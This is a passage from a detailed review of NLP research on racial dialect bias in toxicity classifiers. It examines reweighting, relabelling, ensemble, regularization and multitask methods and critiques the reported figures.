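Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, studied this problem in two tasks where no single word should predict the answer. One was natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a standard dataset, 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" have the label "contradiction" and only 13 have another label. They weighted the training examples so that thousands of common words would each occur about equally often with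 every label. They then compared a model's accuracy on test examples where a word appeared with its usual label to its accuracy on examples where the word appeared with an unusual one.

Models trained on the original data did better on the usual labels, as expected. After reweighting, the advantage shrank somewhat but remained clearly detectable, even in models without pretraining. Serrano and colleagues found that reweighting had weakened the associations between labels and single words but strengthened those between labels and word pairs, from which a large model can relearn the old association.

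They did not study toxicity or dialect, so the finding applies here only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, since AAE shows up in hundreds of words and spellings at once.

Filtering also doesn't correct labels. If annotators called a harmless AAE tweet toxic and the tweet survives the filter, the classifier still learns from the wrong label. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud et al., 2022), a survey, notes that debiasing methods have done less well in toxicity detection than in tasks such as inference, and points to the subjectivity of toxicity as a reason. Subjectivity seems to be only part of the reason. If annotators merely disagreed, their errors would go in both directions, but many of the suspected errors in these datasets lean towards calling AAE toxic.

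A tweet's AAE probability is only weakly correlated with its author being African American. Even if a filter completely removed the link between AAE and toxicity in the training data, the classifier could still link toxicity to other words that African American authors use more often.

### Reweighting and balancing

Instead of discarding tweets, Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, made some of them count for more. They took the method from work on fact verification by Schuster and colleagues (2019). For each two-word phrase $w_j$ and each class $c$, they computed the weighted share of tweets with the phrase that belong to the class:

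$$b_j^c = \frac{\sum_i I[w_j \in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)\,I[y_i = c]}{\sum_i I[w_j \in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)}$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ is the extra weight of tweet $i$. Suppose a phrase occurs in nine tweets labelled "offensive" and one labelled "neither". Without extra weights, the share for "offensive" is 0.9. If the "neither" tweet gets an extra weight of 8, it counts as much as the other nine together, and the share falls to 0.5. The method chooses weights that minimise the sum of every phrase's largest label share, plus a penalty on large weights. Training then multiplies the loss on each tweet by $1+\alpha_i$.

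Mozafari and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on the Davidson data and on a collection by Waseem and Hovy with the labels "racism", "sexism" and "neither". They ran each classifier on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 white-aligned tweets from the TwitterAAE corpus. The table shows the average probability of each class for AAE and white-aligned tweets, and the ratio between the two.

| Class | Before reweighting | Ratio | After reweighting | Ratio |
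|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 4.9% and 0.5% | 10.6 | 2.8% and 0.7% | 3.7 |
| Sexism | 16.2% and 5.5% | 2.9 | about 24% and 9.2% | 2.6 |
| Hate | 5.8% and 2.6% | 2.2 | 4.3% and 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Offensive | 36% and 14.3% | 2.5 | 19.3% and 10.6% | 1.8 |

All four ratios fell, and Mozafari and colleagues count all four as reductions in bias. The "sexism" result hardly counts as one, because the classifier became more likely to call AAE tweets sexist (the 24% figure is calculated from the ratio and the white-aligned percentage). The gap between the groups widened from about 11 points to about 14, and the ratio fell only because the white-aligned percentage rose proportionally more. The "racism" row has the most striking ratio, but it is based on small percentages, and "racism" in the training data is mostly anti-Muslim content.

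The "offensive" row is more impressive. The average probability fell by nearly half for AAE tweets and by about a quarter for white-aligned tweets, so the classifier did not just become more lenient overall. It was trained on the Davidson data, where adversarial training had achieved nothing. The two results use different measures, however. The AAE and white-aligned tweets have no toxicity labels, so the figures here are average probabilities rather than false positive rates. Mozafari and colleagues also tried several versions of their classifier and reported the one that reduced bias most. F1 fell from 91 to 86 on the Davidson data and from 81 to 78 on the other collection. They expected some loss, because the test tweets contain the same links between phrases and labels that the weights were meant to weaken.

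Reweighting cannot add variety to the training data. In the example above, it amounts to repeating one harmless tweet nine times. Serrano and colleagues suggest this as one reason their reweighted models stayed biased, and it should matter a good deal in the Davidson data, where harmless AAE is so scarce.

In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2020, posted online only in 2025), Iftimie and Zinn discarded white-aligned tweets from the Founta data until both dialects were equally common. In one version of the balanced data, each dialect kept its original mix of labels. In another, both dialects had the same mix, so dialect no longer predicted toxicity. On each version they tried Xia and colleagues' adversarial training and a simpler variant called gradient negation, which trains the adversary alongside the classifier and updates the encoder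 to make the adversary's predictions worse.

With the original mix, neither method much reduced the false positive rate for "abusive" on AAE tweets, which was 8.9% with ordinary training, 8.7% with Xia and colleagues' method and 8.9% with gradient negation. With equal mixes, both methods reduced the rate from 10.7% to 8.6%, and Iftimie and Zinn conclude that debiasing works best once the data are balanced.

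Iftimie and Zinn's results can also be read less favourably. Before debiasing, the rate was higher with the balanced label mix (10.7%) than with the original mix (8.9%), so balancing and debiasing together ended up only 0.3 points below ordinary training on the original mix. False positives for "hateful" on AAE tweets rose from 1.5% to 4.4% with Xia and colleagues' method and to 3.4% with gradient negation. Some of the wrongly flagged tweets may have moved from one toxic class to the other. That would also explain why the gains vanished when Iftimie and Zinn merged "abusive" and "hateful" into a single class, though they attribute this to the merged task being easier to begin with.

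*Differential Tweetment* (2021) tested adversarial debiasing and preferential sampling, which duplicates or drops borderline examples until both groups have the same share of harmful labels. Accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary classifier, and bias against AAE fell in many cases, but the effects varied widely between datasets. The paper therefore questions whether such systems behave predictably outside the data used to build them.

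### Asking annotators again

If many of the labels are wrong, the obvious remedy is to get better ones. Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge a tweet differently if they knew more about it. They assigned each crowdworker to one of three conditions and collected five ratings per condition for each of 1,351 tweets from the Founta and Davidson datasets. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the dialect model's estimate of its dialect and was told to treat dialect as a proxy for the author's race. The third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly.

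The workers answered whether a tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. On the question about anyone, the mean score for AAE tweets was 0.55 among workers who saw only the tweet and 0.44 among both those who knew the dialect and those who thought about race. Knowing the dialect lowered the share of "yes" answers from 42.5% to 33.1%, and thinking about race lowered it to 30.1%. On whether the tweet offended the workers themselves, only thinking about race made a significant difference, lowering the mean from 0.33 to 0.25.

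So the labels depend on what annotators know about the author. It's unclear whether the lower ratings are more accurate. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and Sap and colleagues point out that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may adjust their answers. A worker who has read that the author is probably Black might hesitate to call even a nasty tweet offensive.

The ratings by workers who saw only the tweet had a correlation with the original labels of 0.59 for the Davidson data and only 0.33 for the Founta data. These workers answered slightly different questions from the original annotators, but it seems that new annotators would change many labels even without information about dialect.

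### Relabelling through translation

Re-annotating a whole dataset by hand is expensive, so Zhou and colleagues automated the correction. They took AAE tweets that annotators had labelled toxic in the Founta training data. They gave GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, a few examples of AAE sentences paired with white-aligned equivalents and had it rewrite each tweet in white-aligned English. They then classified the rewrites with a model trained on the original labels, and removed a tweet's toxic label only if the model classified its rewrite as non-toxic.

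One tweet, for example, complains about people who are bad at texting and tells them not to be mad "if I forget about yo ass". Annotators had labelled it toxic. GPT-3's rewrite ends "if I forget about you", which the classifier labelled harmless, so the AAE tweet's label was changed to harmless. The rewrites were used only to decide labels. The new classifier trained on the original tweets, so it could learn that "yo ass" often just means "you".

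The procedure changed 954 labels, just over 1% of the roughly 86,000 non-spam tweets in the Founta dataset. The false positive rate for AAE tweets fell from 16.84% to 12.69%, a larger drop than with the hard third. On the self-reported race corpus, the ratio between African American and white authors fell from 1.74 to 1.53. This was the best combination of results in the study, and it fits the idea that the labels were the main problem.

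The classifier still flagged African American authors about one and a half times as often as white authors, and training on a random third of the data had already lowered the ratio to 1.60. Relabelling can only be applied to tweets that the dialect model recognises as AAE, so it does not address other words that are common among African American authors.

Some of the 954 corrections may also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of them and agreed with 84%. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%, which would leave between 80 and 270 wrong corrections. Every correction also changes a label from toxic to harmless. Removing toxic labels from AAE tweets at random would probably lower the false positive rate too, while causing the classifier to miss more abuse, so the lower rate doesn't by itself show that the procedure picked the right tweets.

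Zhou and colleagues meant the experiment to illustrate how much labels matter, and they strongly caution against using the procedure in practice. GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of AAE, and language models sometimes produce toxic text without being prompted to, which could distort the rewrites.

The procedure also assumes that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label. For the complaint about texting this seems right, since "yo ass" works as a pronoun there and nothing gets lost. It is less safe when GPT-3 tones down a real insult, because the softened version then clears a tweet that was meant to hurt. (The opposite mistake, a rewrite that is harsher than the original, only leaves the old label in place.)

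Slurs are the hardest case. If GPT-3 replaces the n-word with "guy", the translation is roughly right when the author used the word among friends, but it removes what made the tweet toxic when an outsider used the word as an insult. Telling these uses apart requires knowing who is speaking to whom, which a dialect label doesn't show.

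## Classifiers that use the dialect label

In Sap and colleagues' experiment, annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call AAE offensive. A classifier could also use dialect information, whereas Xia and colleagues tried to remove it with adversarial training. One way is to send flagged AAE posts to a second classifier that specialises in AAE. Another is to train a single network to recognise both dialect and offensive language.

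### A second check on flagged AAE posts

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) presents an ensemble of three models. A general BERT classifier first decides whether a post is toxic. If it flags the post, the dialect model estimates the probability that the post is in AAE. If that probability is at least 0.6, a second BERT classifier makes the final decision; otherwise, the post stays flagged. The researchers chose this low cutoff because few tweets in the toxicity datasets reach 0.8.

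The second BERT had an extra training step, in which it learned to fill in masked words in tweets from the TwitterAAE corpus. It then trained on only the AAE tweets in the toxicity dataset. Halevy and colleagues hoped that familiarity with ordinary AAE would help it tell harmless AAE from toxic AAE, much as knowing the dialect seemed to help annotators. But it still learned from the original labels, which marked 84% of the AAE tweets in the Founta data and 98% of those in the Davidson data as toxic.

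The second classifier runs only on flagged posts, so it can remove flags but not add them. The ensemble's false positive rate for AAE therefore can't be higher than that of its first stage, and its false negative rate can't be lower. Removing half of the flags on AAE posts at random would halve the false positive rate, but it would also let through half of the correctly flagged posts. A lower false positive rate therefore means little unless the false negative rate is reported with it.

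### Disparate impact

Halevy and colleagues objected to judging debiasing methods by false positive rates alone, because so few AAE tweets in these datasets have a harmless label. They added disparate impact, which compares how often the classifier gives each outcome in the two groups, whatever the annotators thought:

$$\mathrm{DI}_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{P(\text{not flagged}\mid\text{AAE})}{P(\text{not flagged}\mid\text{other})}, \qquad \mathrm{DI}_{\text{toxic}} = \frac{P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{AAE})}{P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{other})}$$

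A ratio of 1 means both groups get the outcome equally often, and the researchers treat 0.8 to 1.2 as acceptable. The lower limit matches the "four-fifths rule" for hiring in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under that rule, a selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

Disparate impact uses all the AAE tweets in a test set, and wrong test labels can't distort it. But it assumes that both groups should be flagged equally often. A classifier that matched every label in the Founta data would flag 84% of AAE tweets and 26% of the others, a ratio of 3.2. It would fail on this measure whether the annotators were biased or the AAE tweets in this dataset really were more toxic.

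The two ratios can also suggest very different levels of bias. In the Davidson data, annotators labelled 80% of the non-AAE tweets toxic. If a classifier flags that share of them, its "toxic" ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if it flags every AAE tweet. The ensemble's "toxic" ratio on this data was 1.22, which looks almost acceptable. But its "harmless" ratio was 0.11, so an AAE tweet was about one ninth as likely as a non-AAE tweet to go unflagged.

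### Less than one tweet

Halevy and colleagues tested the ensemble on the Davidson and Founta data and on two larger sets that combine these with smaller collections. The toxic label covers everything harmful in one combined set and only hate in the other. The table shows results for BERT alone and for the ensemble, averaged over ten training runs.

| Dataset | False positive rate, AAE | False negative rate, AAE | F1, all tweets |
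|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 30.8% → 26.2% | 0.2% → 0.4% | 97.9 → 97.8 |
| Founta | 22.9% → 18.3% | 0.1% → 1.6% | 89.6 → 89.6 |
| Combined, toxic | 30.0% → 27.7% | 0.8% → 1.6% | 89.0 → 88.7 |
| Combined, hate | 3.5% → 0.8% | 52.4% → 79.5% | 52.2 → 51.6 |

On the Founta data, the ensemble reduced wrong flags on AAE tweets without lowering F1, but the reduction averaged less than one tweet. The test set had only 117 AAE tweets, of which annotators had labelled 17 (14.5%) harmless. BERT alone wrongly flagged 3.9 of the 17 on average, and the ensemble flagged 3.1. Among the 100 labelled toxic, the number missed rose from 0.1 to 1.6, so the ensemble missed about two more toxic tweets for every wrong flag it avoided.

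Some of this difference may not come from the second classifier. For tweets outside AAE, the ensemble returns the first classifier's answer, so its error rates there should equal those of BERT alone. On the Davidson data, however, the false positive rate for these tweets was 12.1% for the ensemble and 10.8% for BERT alone. The ensemble's first stage was apparently not the same trained model as the BERT it was compared with, and the figures for AAE will contain the same kind of variation.

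Disparate impact on the Founta data remained far outside the acceptable range, at 3.24 for "toxic" and 0.18 for "harmless", which is roughly the imbalance in the labels. To lower the "toxic" ratio to 1.2 without flagging more non-AAE tweets, the ensemble would have to flag about 38 of the 117 AAE tweets instead of about 101. It would then contradict at least 62 of the 100 "toxic" labels on those tweets.

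With the stricter cutoff of 0.8, only seven AAE tweets remain in the Founta test set, and the reported error rates imply that only one had a harmless label. BERT alone and the ensemble matched the annotators' labels on all seven in every run, so the experiment can't show whether the ensemble helps with tweets that the dialect model labels as AAE with high confidence. The Davidson test set had only 13 harmless AAE tweets even at the lower cutoff, and Halevy and colleagues drew no firm conclusions from it.

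On the combined hate data, BERT alone missed about half of the hateful AAE tweets, and the ensemble missed four in five. With BERT, AAE tweets were 1.2 times as likely as other tweets to be labelled hateful, and with the ensemble they were less than half as likely. F1 barely changed because AAE tweets make up only 5% of the data. Halevy and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble introduced a bias in favour of AAE here, but they consider this dataset uninformative because every classifier did badly on it.

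They also offer the more general defence that a higher false negative rate for AAE may be a good sign, because a classifier that overcomes the annotators' bias will appear to miss toxic tweets when scored against their labels. This is plausible for the Founta data, but less so for the combined hate data, where annotators labelled nearly equal shares of AAE and other tweets hateful (8% and 7%). Someone would have to read the tweets to tell whether the ensemble corrected bad labels or missed real abuse.

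### Penalising words or differences in scores

Halevy and colleagues compared the ensemble with two existing methods that change the training objective. The first is explanation regularization, which Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, developed for classifiers that react to words such as "Muslim", "gay" or "black" in any context. It estimates a word's importance $\phi(w)$ by hiding the word and measuring how much the classifier's score changes. Training then minimises

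$$\mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the usual loss, $S$ is a list of words and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If hiding "black" changes the score a lot, the penalty is large, and the classifier has to rely more on the rest of the post. In the simple version, called occlusion, the surrounding words stay as they are. In the other, a language model also varies the neighbouring words and the method averages the results. This measures what the word contributes by itself, so the classifier remains free to react to hateful combinations that contain it.

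Kennedy and colleagues trained classifiers on posts from the social network Gab and tested them on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned the listed groups. They assumed that none of the articles contained hate speech. Ordinary BERT correctly labeled 77.8% of the articles as not hateful. The second version with a strong penalty raised this to 90.1%, while F1 on Gab posts fell only from 67.9 to 66.7. Deleting the listed words gave a similar result on the articles (89.8%) but lowered F1 to 63.4.

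Halevy and colleagues hoped the method would help a classifier account for context when labeling tweets that contain the n-word or phrases like "yo ass". The results were inconsistent. On the Founta data, the simple version lowered the AAE false positive rate from 22.9% to 20.6%, a difference of about 0.4 of a tweet. On the combined toxic data, the simple version raised the rate from 30.0% to 39.2%, and the other version raised it to 31.9%.

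The second method, MinDiff, comes from Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*. Unlike adversarial training, MinDiff looks only at the final scores of harmless examples and penalises any difference between how they are distributed in the two groups:

$$L_{\text{primary}}(f(X), Y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(f(X_0), f(X_1)\mid Y=0\big)$$

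Here $f(X_0)$ and $f(X_1)$ are the scores in the two groups, $Y=0$ restricts them to harmless examples, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds the average similarity of scores within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. It is zero if the distributions match. If harmless AAE tweets have the same distribution of scores as other harmless tweets, any threshold gives equal false positive rates, as equality of opportunity requires. The group label is necessary only during training.

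Prost and colleagues tested MinDiff on a classifier that predicts income from census data. MinDiff reduced the difference in false positive rates between men and women from 12 percentage points to less than one, and accuracy stayed above 83%, compared with 84.5% without it.

MinDiff failed in Halevy and colleagues' experiments. On the Founta data it had the lowest AAE false positive rate of all the methods, 8.2%, but it missed 53% of the toxic AAE tweets, and F1 fell to 43 with a standard deviation of 45. Such a large spread suggests that about half of the ten runs produced a classifier that flagged nothing. One likely reason is that the penalty was based on very few tweets. The Founta data contain about 200 harmless AAE tweets at the 0.6 cutoff, of which about 160 would be in the training set, so the failure probably reflects the dataset more than MinDiff itself.

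### Which features of AAE trigger flags

Halevy and colleagues read the tweets for at least one run of the ensemble. That run misclassified 17 AAE tweets, of which annotators had labeled seven harmless and ten toxic. These counts are consistent with the combined toxic data.

All seven wrongly flagged tweets contain the n-word, "ass", "bitch" or "hoe". In four, the author uses such a word about or to someone else, as in a retweet that is close to a rap lyric about an ex-girlfriend. In two, the word is neutral. One describes some children on bikes as "bad ass", and the other uses the n-word to mean roughly "guys". The seventh is a string of insults about someone's mental illness, and the researchers agree with the ensemble's label rather than the annotators'.

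Of the ten apparent misses, Halevy and colleagues consider five harmless, including "yall trash but cold", and two unclear. The five harmless tweets and the insults about mental illness make six wrong labels out of 17, or 35%. This supports their argument that error rates can understate what a debiasing method achieves. But they were judging their own ensemble, and some of their decisions are debatable. In one of the five "harmless" tweets, the writer warns that if he is smiling, he is either about to kill "u" or in a terrible state. The researchers decided this was not a threat because it names no target.

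Halevy and colleagues agree with the annotators that the other three misses are toxic. One tells Haitians to kill themselves and uses a homophobic slur, and another mocks Black people as "coloreds" in imitation dialect. The third, in heavily abbreviated spelling, calls triple talaq, a form of instant divorce practised by some Muslims, a social menace and demands rights for Muslim women, so its toxicity is debatable. The general classifier had flagged all three tweets, but the dialect model classified them as AAE, and the second classifier then labelled them non-toxic. None would have counted as AAE at a cutoff of 0.8. Halevy and colleagues suspect that the second classifier missed the two attacks on Black people because its training data, which consisted only of AAE tweets, contained few examples of such abuse. The method was meant to protect Black users, but it let through attacks on them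 and gives people who want to avoid moderation a reason to imitate AAE spelling.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, studied such triggers on a larger scale. They trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson data and another on the part of the Founta data still available on Twitter, and ran both on 50,000 TwitterAAE tweets with an AAE probability of at least 0.9. They replaced each swear word in about 6,000 tweets with a milder word of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" or "man" for the n-word.

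| Label | All AAE tweets | Tweets with swear words | Same tweets, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate (Davidson) | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate (Founta) | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Rewording reduced the Founta classifier's use of the "hate" label by four fifths, the largest relative change. Swear words and slurs clearly have a large effect on the labels. Yet both classifiers still flagged more than half of the reworded tweets, partly because the rewording often failed. In a sample of 50, only 78% of the tweets had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. But even if the Founta classifier flagged every failed rewrite, it must also have flagged over 40% of the successful ones, compared with 25% of AAE tweets in general. For example, it labeled "Nah you my man bruh" abusive, and the other classifier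 labeled it offensive.

Harris and colleagues then searched the 50,000 tweets for four groups of words and phrases typical of AAE grammar: auxiliary verbs ("finna", "we was"), aspectual markers ("he be"), preverbal markers ("ain't") and multiple negation ("don't never"). The Davidson classifier labeled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each group offensive, compared with 28% overall. The Founta classifier also labeled tweets in each group "abusive" at close to its overall rate. Only 138 tweets contained multiple negation, too few to support firm conclusions.

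Harris and colleagues conclude that these features have little effect on the classifiers. They may be right, but their comparison is a weak test because every tweet in it was very likely AAE. It shows that the classifiers flag AAE tweets with "finna" no more often than AAE tweets without it, but not how they would treat the same tweet in white-aligned English, which the researchers recommend testing next. Törnberg's paired messages come closer to such a test, and most language models treated the AAE version as more toxic. However, his messages were confrontational and his models were much newer, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

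### Learning dialect and offensiveness together

The ensemble needs the dialect model every time it flags a post, so an error in the dialect prediction can change the outcome. Spliethöver and colleagues instead used dialect labels only in training. Their network has one shared encoder, based on the language model DeBERTa, and six small classifiers that take its representation of a post as input. Five predict aspects of biased language that annotators judged in the Social Bias Inference Corpus: whether a post is offensive, whether the offence is intentional, whether the post is lewd, whether it targets a social group, and whether its author belongs to that group. The sixth predicts whether the post is in AAE.

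Training rotates through the six tasks, and each one adjusts the shared encoder, which encourages it to represent dialect clearly instead of obscuring it. The idea is that a network that can recognise "ass" as part of a dialect is less likely to mistake it for a sign of lewdness. After training, only the classifier for the aspect of interest is needed.

The corpus has no dialect labels, so Spliethöver and colleagues generated them with a classifier they had trained on TwitterAAE. This classifier did better than the dialect model on the balanced test set, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.74 for AAE, but on the full test set its precision was still only 0.07.

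To separate the effect of the dialect task from that of learning several aspects at once, they trained four versions of the network, which learned either a single aspect or all five together, with or without the dialect task. The table shows how many percentage points higher the false positive rate was for AAE posts than for other posts, averaged over five training runs. For "target group", a false positive is a post that the network wrongly labels as aimed at a social group.

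| Aspect | One aspect | One aspect and dialect | Five aspects | Five aspects and dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 18.2 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 16.4 |
| Intentional | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Lewd | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Target group | 17.8 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 14.9 |
| Author in the group | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

Adding dialect helped most when the network's only other task was detecting offensive posts. The false positive rate for AAE fell from 37.2% to 35.4%, and the share of offensive AAE posts it caught rose from 91.8% to 93.8%, whereas the ensemble reduced false positives but missed more offensive posts. But the test set has only 191 harmless AAE posts, so the network's drop in false positives amounts to three or four posts. Spliethöver and colleagues report that this drop is statistically significant, but their test compares training runs on the same posts, so it doesn't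 account for how few posts there are.

Learning all five aspects without dialect worked better still, with a false positive rate of 33.1%. Adding dialect to that version raised the rate to 35.3%. The pattern for "target group" is similar. Adding dialect to the single-aspect version lowered the false positive rate for AAE from 32.6% to 26.9%, but the network also recognised fewer of the AAE posts that did target a group (80.0%, down from 85.9%). No version narrowed the gap for intent. Spliethöver and colleagues conclude that modelling dialect makes the results fairer, particularly for networks that learn a single aspect. Their tables support this for offensiveness, but most of the benefit seems to come from learning related aspects together.

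Learning all five aspects together could help partly by preventing contradictory labels. The networks that learned one aspect at a time labelled 59 posts intentionally offensive but not offensive, which is impossible by definition, while the networks that learned all five labelled none that way.

The last row of the table is misleading, because the single-aspect network without the dialect task had no gap only because it never predicted that an author belonged to the group. Group membership is the aspect that matters most for reclaimed slurs, and dialect did make a difference to it. With the dialect task, the single-aspect network recognised 15% of the 38 AAE posts that annotators had attributed to group members. In two posts with the n-word spelled with a final "-a", both versions trained on dialect identified the author as a group member, and both versions without it did not. But even the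 best version found only 30% of the 38 posts, and it was wrong about roughly two thirds of the AAE posts it attributed to group members.
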